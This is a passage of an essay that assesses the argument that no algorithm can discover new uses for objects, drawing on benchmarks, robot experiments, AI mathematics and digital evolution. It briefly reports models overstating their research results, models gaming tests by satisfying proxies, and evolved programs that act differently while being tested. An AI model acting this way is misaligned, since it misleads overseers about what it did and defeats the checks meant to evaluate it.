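Rapaport also asks why a machine would need a perfect model when people manage with very incomplete ones. Both criticisms apply to the argument by Roli and colleagues. Nobody can list all the uses of an engine block, but this is a limit on knowledge and does not establish a logical impossibility. People still find new uses without a complete list.

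Some physical processes may be beyond any program, and the brain could depend on them. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, think researchers should investigate this possibility seriously, but point out that nobody has proved that any undecidable process exists in nature. Every proof of undecidability in physics concerns a model with something infinite in it, such as unlimited precision, and the real world may contain nothing infinite.

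### Naming a use and recognizing one

The phrase "crack coconuts on the engine block" has 34 characters, including spaces. There are 27³⁴, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸, strings of that length made from 26 letters and a space. A simple program can print them all in alphabetical order, and the coconut use will be among them, so the program can express the use without anyone having defined it. But at a billion strings a second it would need about 10²² times the age of the universe to finish. Almost everything it printed would be gibberish, so the hard part is producing sensible candidates and recognizing the good ones.

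Kauffman and Roli considered a similar objection. They accept that set theory applies to real numbers, because we can write each one as an endless string of symbols from a known alphabet. They argue that uses that do not exist yet have no names, so we do not know which symbols we would need. But names are also strings from a known alphabet. The word "laser", for example, was new in the late 1950s but used only existing letters.

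Their other, better reply is that meaning comes first and symbols later. Their example is the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible 410-page book. A real book there differs from a random sequence of letters because of the meaning a reader gives it. Similarly, somebody who came across the letters l-a-s-e-r in 1900 would have learned nothing about lasers. This is true, so the case against algorithms has to rest on how a system recognizes what is useful, which the facts about lists, sets and names do not settle.

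### What learning adds

A program that learns might acquire this ability from examples. In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader wonders why such a system would need a predefined list of uses. Roli and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection, in which a network might add new symbols to its own ontology because deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, can find correlations that nobody suspected. They reply that the network can find correlations only among variables its designers defined, and that it improves only by an evaluation function, or score, that the designers chose. Without a goal, every accidental regularity would matter as much as any other.

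Both statements are largely accurate, but neither limits algorithms much. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained a network on 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube videos. The variables were the values of pixels, and the score depended mainly on how well the network reconstructed the images. One of its units came to respond strongly to cats' faces, although nobody had given it the category "cat". The designers had chosen pixels as the variables, but nearly anything we can photograph can be represented as a pattern of pixels. The human eye also has a fixed set of receptors, and we don't conclude from this that people can see only what their genes have defined.

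Algorithms operate deductively, but this also matters less than it seems, because what they deduce can follow from data they read as well as from their own instructions. Kauffman and Roli are right that a theorem contains no information beyond its axioms and rules of inference. The exact version for programs is that if a program p runs without input and prints x, the shortest program that prints x is no longer than p. But if p also reads data d, x can contain roughly as much information as p and d together. The data may come from a camera or a laboratory and include facts that the programmers never knew.

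In the January 2021 draft, Kauffman and Roli told a story that seems to grant this. A robot mining on a distant planet slides into a rock and gets a dent in its side, which happens to fit the pieces of obsidian that stick out of rocks there. When the dent catches on one, the robot cannot turn. It can detect this from its own movements, so it can now use the dent to find obsidian. A new variable, they write, is "created and added to the program". They left the story out of the published version, and in 2022 they and Jaeger denied that robots can exploit new affordances. They had used the story to show that nobody could have predicted the dent, which fits their later view. But the robot's adaptive control program let it use the dent without having predicted it.

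Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands describe a similar case in real hardware, in which Garvie and colleagues used an evolutionary search algorithm to design circuits that steer robots by sight. The algorithm varied the sizes of transistors on a chip and the connections between them, and the circuits evolved directly on the chip. The resulting circuits relied on stray electrical effects peculiar to the spot where they had evolved, and worked much worse on another part of the same chip. The algorithm had no representation of these effects, yet it found circuits that used them. This counts against the claim that a program can exploit only the properties in its ontology. It does not show that a program can have goals of its own, because people had chosen the goal.

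Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands draw a different lesson. Algorithmic equivalents of the circuits did not behave the same way, and they find it hard to imagine how anyone could show that what happened in the chip was computable. Their doubt is reasonable, but the equivalents may have failed just because the physics was too detailed to copy. An ordinary algorithm also found the circuits, whether or not what they did was computable.

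### The frame problem and relevance

Long before Kauffman, philosophers asked how a machine could recognize what matters. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation in 1965, Hubert Dreyfus argued that people understand a situation through a sense of context that they cannot write down as facts and rules. Four years later, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what they called the frame problem. A program that reasons in logic needs statements of both what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Painting a block, for example, changes its colour but not its position. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might have to write nearly 100,000 statements, almost all of them about facts that an action does not affect.

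Logicians later found much shorter ways to say this. But philosophers had begun to use the name for the broader problem of how a system can find what is relevant among everything it knows without checking it all. Roli and colleagues mean this broader problem, which they credit to Dreyfus as well as to McCarthy and Hayes. Dreyfus was mostly criticizing programs built from hand-written facts and rules, and their poor performance on common sense supported his criticism. He later argued that neural networks would generalize as people do only if they shared human needs and had something like a human body. Roli and colleagues extend the criticism to every possible algorithm, so they need a reason that does not depend on how a program works.

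In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that an algorithm operates in a "small world" where every problem is already well defined, while an organism lives in a "large world" of scarce and ambiguous cues and has to work out what is relevant before it can apply any rule. They call this relevance realization and argue that nobody can formalize it completely, because the features that might be relevant cannot all be listed and have no property in common. Treating the task as a search leads to a regress, since a program must first decide where to search, which is another problem of relevance.

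If the regress were unavoidable, it would stop organisms too. Jaeger and colleagues explain that a bacterium escapes it because trial and error over many generations has left it with habits that usually work, so it does not deliberate about which chemicals matter. But a program can also start from settings found by trial and error, as a trained neural network does. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the program is still pursuing somebody else's goal, but that reply repeats the argument about self-maintenance and does not strengthen the regress argument.

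They call theirs an "incompleteness argument", meaning that no formal model will capture relevance realization in its entirety, and they allow that algorithms can "superficially mimic" it. Jaeger had similarly called true AGI "extremely unlikely", rather than impossible, within the current algorithmic framework of AI research in 2023. An incomplete model might still be good enough to find a new use for an engine block. We can only find out whether today's programs can do so by testing them.

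## How people and machines find new uses

Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open coconuts. Throwing them at a wall doesn't break them, and its only tool is the engine block it has been using as a paperweight. While moving at random, the robot may bump into the block and detect something hard and sharp, or it may push the block to the left. Roli and colleagues ask how the robot could know that the sharp corner matters and the push does not.

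Cracking the coconut may also take several coordinated actions. In *What is consciousness?*, Kauffman and Roli (2023) describe the robot turning the block by 40 degrees, tipping it to an angle of 24 degrees and then driving the coconut against one of the block's corners. Robots often learn by keeping changes that bring them a little closer to a goal, but here nothing improves until the coconut cracks, so the robot would succeed only by chance.

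In 2022 Roli and colleagues concluded that the robot cannot connect the steps. Kauffman and Roli make a much weaker claim, that a robot will rarely find such a sequence and that the search would take far longer than the time it has. They therefore concede that an algorithm with a body can find a new use. How long that takes remains open and depends on how the robot searches.

If each of the three actions has 100 possible settings, there are a million combinations. At ten seconds a trial, the robot would need about four months to try them all. A simulator that ran a thousand trials a second would need less than 20 minutes, and a robot that already knew that nuts break against hard edges could skip most of the trials. Kauffman and Roli would object that nobody has defined the space of possible actions. But a robot has a fixed set of motors, so everything it can do is some sequence of commands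 to them. That space is enormous, so searching it is hard but not impossible.

They also accept that evolution found new uses by chance, without insight, and say of this process that "it works but it is slow". If blind trials can find new uses in nature, a robot's blind trials should sometimes find them too.

### Tests of improvised tool use

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested people and AI models on problems of this sort. GPT-4 wrote 1,683 everyday problems, which people then checked. Of the 1,306 that had a solution, 82% required using an object for something it was not made for, such as a wine bottle as a rolling pin. On a sample of 323 problems, a randomly chosen person's answer was right 65.1% of the time, against 35% to 42% for most of the models. The models often proposed physically impossible steps, but GPT-4 lost many of its points by offering solutions to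 problems that had none. When the researchers collected several answers to each problem, GPT-4 was slightly better than the average person at finding a solution that worked.

Later tests are harder. For *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 describe about 3,800 household objects, including each part's physical properties and possible uses. They then worked backwards from an unusual use, such as cutting tape with the edge of a key, to a situation in which it was the best solution. In each of 14,000 tasks, a model received a list of the available objects and their properties, and had to choose an object, the relevant part and a way to use it. On average, ten models chose the right object in 51.5% of tasks, but both the right object and the right part in only 19.1%. They did worse on rarer uses, as Kauffman would expect.

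These scores are hard to interpret because the main results include no human scores. A model also gets no credit for naming a different part that would have worked. GPT-5.2 generated the tasks and still scored only 18.2%, so either solving the tasks is much harder than generating them or the answer key is too strict. All ten models are much weaker than today's strongest.

In *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) had models inspect pictures of the objects and their parts. Even the strongest models were right less than 25% of the time. They focused on conspicuous objects that did not help, or attributed properties to parts without evidence from the pictures. However, training an open model on 868 other tasks more than doubled its score in the best case, which suggests much of the weakness came from a lack of practice.

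The system closest to the coconut robot is described in *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026). Their robot arm could already pull a puck towards itself with a toy hockey stick. They replaced the stick with a selfie stick, a walking cane, two crowbars and other objects. GPT-5.2 suggested features of the stick that might affect the result, and the system tested them by changing one at a time in a simulator and trying the task again. The length of the shaft and the angle of the blade made a large difference, but the thickness of the blade did not. This directly answers the question of how a robot could identify which properties are relevant. Akbulut and colleagues agree with Kauffman that it is impractical to list every feature of an object, but the robot needs only enough of them to do the task.

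The system found 90% of the suitable tools for pulling, 40% of those for scooping sweets out of a bowl, and 66.7% of the boxes that a four-legged robot could climb on to reach a shelf. GPT-5.2, choosing from a picture without the simulator, found 20%, 0% and 0%. The robots had a large advantage because they could already do each task with one tool, and people had chosen the task. The system also could not discover a relevant feature unless GPT-5.2 suggested it. These results show that a program can find substitutes for a familiar tool, which is easier than inventing a way to open coconuts from scratch.

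Psychologists use a different test, in which people list unusual uses for a common object such as a brick. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) review comparisons of models and people on this and similar tests in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*. They find that models usually beat the average person by about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations, but warn that these figures are probably upper limits because the models may have seen the tests in their training data. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) compared models with 100,000 people in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, partly by having them name words as unrelated as possible. GPT-4 beat the average person but not the average among the top-scoring half of people.

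The best evidence for Kauffman's side concerns the range of ideas. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, compared 240 people's lists of uses for a brick with lists from 66 models. The people's ideas more often fell outside the usual groups, such as building things or weighing things down. Raters found people's lists slightly more original the further the lists went into areas that the models rarely reached, so these were not just bad ideas that the models had avoided. Models from many developers therefore seem to miss the same good ideas. But Moon and colleagues attribute this partly to training and settings that favour probable answers, and a model's usual answers are poor evidence of what no algorithm could produce.

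### Conversation and mathematics

Kauffman and Roli also predicted that computers without bodies will never pass the Turing test if passing requires finding new affordances. In the test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran such a test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Judges exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character.

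So either passing the Turing test does not require finding new affordances, or a computer without a body can find them. Kauffman and Roli could reasonably choose the first answer, since a five-minute chat involves no physical tasks such as opening a coconut. That would save their argument, but the Turing test would no longer be evidence for it.

Roli and colleagues compare the coconut robot's problem with mathematical discovery, so mathematics is a better test. They cite Andrew Wiles, who described working on Fermat's last theorem as stumbling through a series of dark rooms until he found the light switch in each. They say that every move to a new room is an insight, and that insight "is not algorithmic".

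AI systems have since solved many open problems in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

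The programs' proofs were implicit in the axioms, as Roli and colleagues could point out, but so was Wiles's proof. A computer can check that each step of a proof is valid, but this doesn't show whether the step brings it closer to the result, so a program looking for a proof is in much the same position as the robot that has turned its engine block by 40 degrees. Trying every possible proof would take far too long, so the programs must have had an algorithmic way of choosing promising steps, whether or not we call it insight.

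The record is much weaker in AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. This fits the view that machines struggle to invent new methods, but it fits less well with Roli and colleagues' explanation. The models did badly even though each experiment produced a score, which gave them the signal of progress that the coconut robot lacks.

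### Surprise, mimicry and digital evolution

Roli and colleagues expected people to point to surprising behaviour by machines. They give the same answer as they do for chess programs, and extend it to programs whose output nobody can predict without running them in full. Because these programs are still algorithmic, Roli and colleagues would not count anything they do as new, however surprising.

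Some of the surprises look very much like new uses. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes models that satisfy an easily measured stand-in for a goal, such as passing a test, while getting around the purpose of the task. Such a model uses the test as a shortcut, though its designers meant it as a check.

Another objection, which Roli and colleagues call "quite serious", is that it may be impossible to tell by observation whether a system is a real agent or a sophisticated algorithm that mimics one. If so, they admit, their argument may have no practical importance. People easily mistake simple mechanisms for agents. Roli and colleagues mention a spot of red light in a San Francisco museum that seemed to dodge visitors' hands, though it ran on simple feedback. They again answer that their account of organisms explains more than its rivals do, but that doesn't give us a way to recognize an algorithm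 that has found a new use.

A fair test would specify the goal, to avoid the dispute about whose goal it is, and use unfamiliar objects made after the model's training ended. If robots solved such problems about as often and as quickly as people do, Kauffman and Roli's claim that robots succeed only rarely and slowly would be false. One could then defend the stronger 2022 claim only by counting every solution as implicit in the program.

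Roli and colleagues' claim about digital evolution has the same difficulty. They say that such simulations always stall, because the programs can exploit only resources that somebody built in at the start. In Avida, a system from the 1990s, short programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for computing time. A 2003 experiment with Avida supports their point about progress. Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded the programs for doing logical operations, and 23 of 50 populations evolved the most complex one. When the researchers rewarded only that operation, no population evolved it.

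But Avida's programs also found a use that nobody had planned. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed the fast ones. The programs evolved to use the inputs he supplied in the test as a warning, which he had not intended, and stopped copying themselves until the test was over.

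In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used no reward. They ran random programs in pairs that could overwrite each other. In many runs, programs that copied themselves appeared and spread, though the researchers had not programmed them to reproduce. It is still an open question whether a simulation can keep producing new things indefinitely, as life has.

### Whether the mind is partly quantum

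If algorithms cannot find new uses, Kauffman and Roli need to explain how people do. They say that we "just see" them, and in *What is consciousness?* they propose a mechanism based on quantum physics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states, until a measurement collapses it to one of them. Two systems are entangled when we cannot fully describe the state of one without the other. Kauffman and Roli suggest that the mind entangles with the world and then collapses the superposition to a single state. In their account, we experience that state as a quale, a felt quality such as the redness of red, in which a set of coordinated uses "light up" together. This would explain how we manage jobs in which the early steps bring no reward.

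They first argue that no classical system, meaning one that obeys the physics of everyday objects, could model possible uses. A statement and its denial cannot both be true, but it can be possible both that a lung will become a swim bladder and that it will not. They conclude that possibilities violate the laws of logic that classical systems obey. But "it may rain" and "it may not rain" do not contradict each other, and weather programs on ordinary computers handle both every day.

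They also point out that neither insight nor collapse is a deduction. But a coin toss isn't a deduction either, and it doesn't produce insight. In standard quantum theory, the result of a collapse is random, so the mind would have to steer it towards useful results.

Kauffman and Roli think parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, provides evidence that minds can do this. Quantum random number generators around the world are said to behave less randomly during great public events, such as the death of Nelson Mandela. Kauffman and Roli put this result at 7.3 sigma, which would happen by chance about once in 7 trillion tries. They also cite 28 double-slit experiments by the parapsychologist Dean Radin and others. In these experiments, light passing through two slits makes a pattern of stripes, and people tried to change the pattern by thought. Kauffman and Roli report a weak effect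 at 5.2 sigma and give the odds against chance as 50 million to one, though 5.2 sigma is closer to 10 million to one.

Such numbers make chance an unlikely explanation, but they cannot rule out faulty equipment or a flexible choice of which events and hours to count. Jan Walleczek and Nikolaus von Stillfried checked for such errors in a 2019 study of the double-slit experiment. They commissioned Radin to repeat it over 10,000 trials without knowing which were controls. The predicted effect did not appear, but a significant one did appear in a sham experiment with nobody present. That false result was weak (p = 0.021) and could be due to chance, but it was larger than the effect Radin had reported for human minds. Kauffman acknowledged in an interview with John Horgan for Scientific American, *Scientific Seeker Stuart Kauffman on Free Will, God, ESP and Other Mysteries*, that almost all scientists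 dismiss Radin's evidence, though he thought it deserved an open mind.

Kauffman and Roli add that entanglement would make telepathy physically possible. Standard quantum theory implies the opposite, because measuring one of two entangled particles cannot send a message to whoever holds the other.

Physicists object more generally that a superposition is useful only while the system stays isolated, and that contact with the surroundings quickly destroys it, a process called decoherence. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire. Kauffman and Roli reply that some biological molecules may hover between quantum and classical behaviour and lose their quantum properties slowly. Even if they are right about single molecules, their proposal requires the brain to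 entangle widely with the world, and such entanglement causes decoherence.

Kauffman and Roli hope to build "trans-Turing systems" from such molecules. These systems would have both quantum and classical inputs and outputs, and living cells may already be an example. But quantum computers can compute only what ordinary computers can, though they do some of it much faster. Kauffman and Roli do not identify anything a trans-Turing system could compute that a Turing machine could not.

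The physicist Roger Penrose tried to solve this problem in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), starting from Gödel's theorem. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic and proves only truths, there is a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, then G would be false, but F proves only truths. So F does not prove G, which means G is true. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see this for any such system, so their understanding cannot itself be a formal system or an algorithm. Because standard quantum theory is computable, he thought the brain must use new physics, in which gravity causes collapse in a way that no program can reproduce. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that this process happens in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. In their theory collapse gives rise to consciousness, whereas Kauffman and Roli propose that the mind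 causes the collapse.

Penrose's argument has a well-known gap. We can see that G is true only if we know that F proves no falsehoods. If F were complex enough to describe a mathematician's whole mind, we might have no way of knowing that. A program can also prove that if F is consistent, then G is true. Still, unlike Kauffman and Roli, Penrose offers a definite mathematical reason for thinking that the mind is not an algorithm.

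Roli and colleagues do not use the quantum proposal in their 2022 paper. They mention Penrose only to support their point about mathematical insight, and they base their case on agency and affordances, so a reader can reject everything about quantum minds and still accept their argument. But without the quantum proposal, they have no explanation of how people find new uses. If a brain is a physical system that a program could imitate closely enough, an argument that no algorithm can find new uses would apply to people as well.
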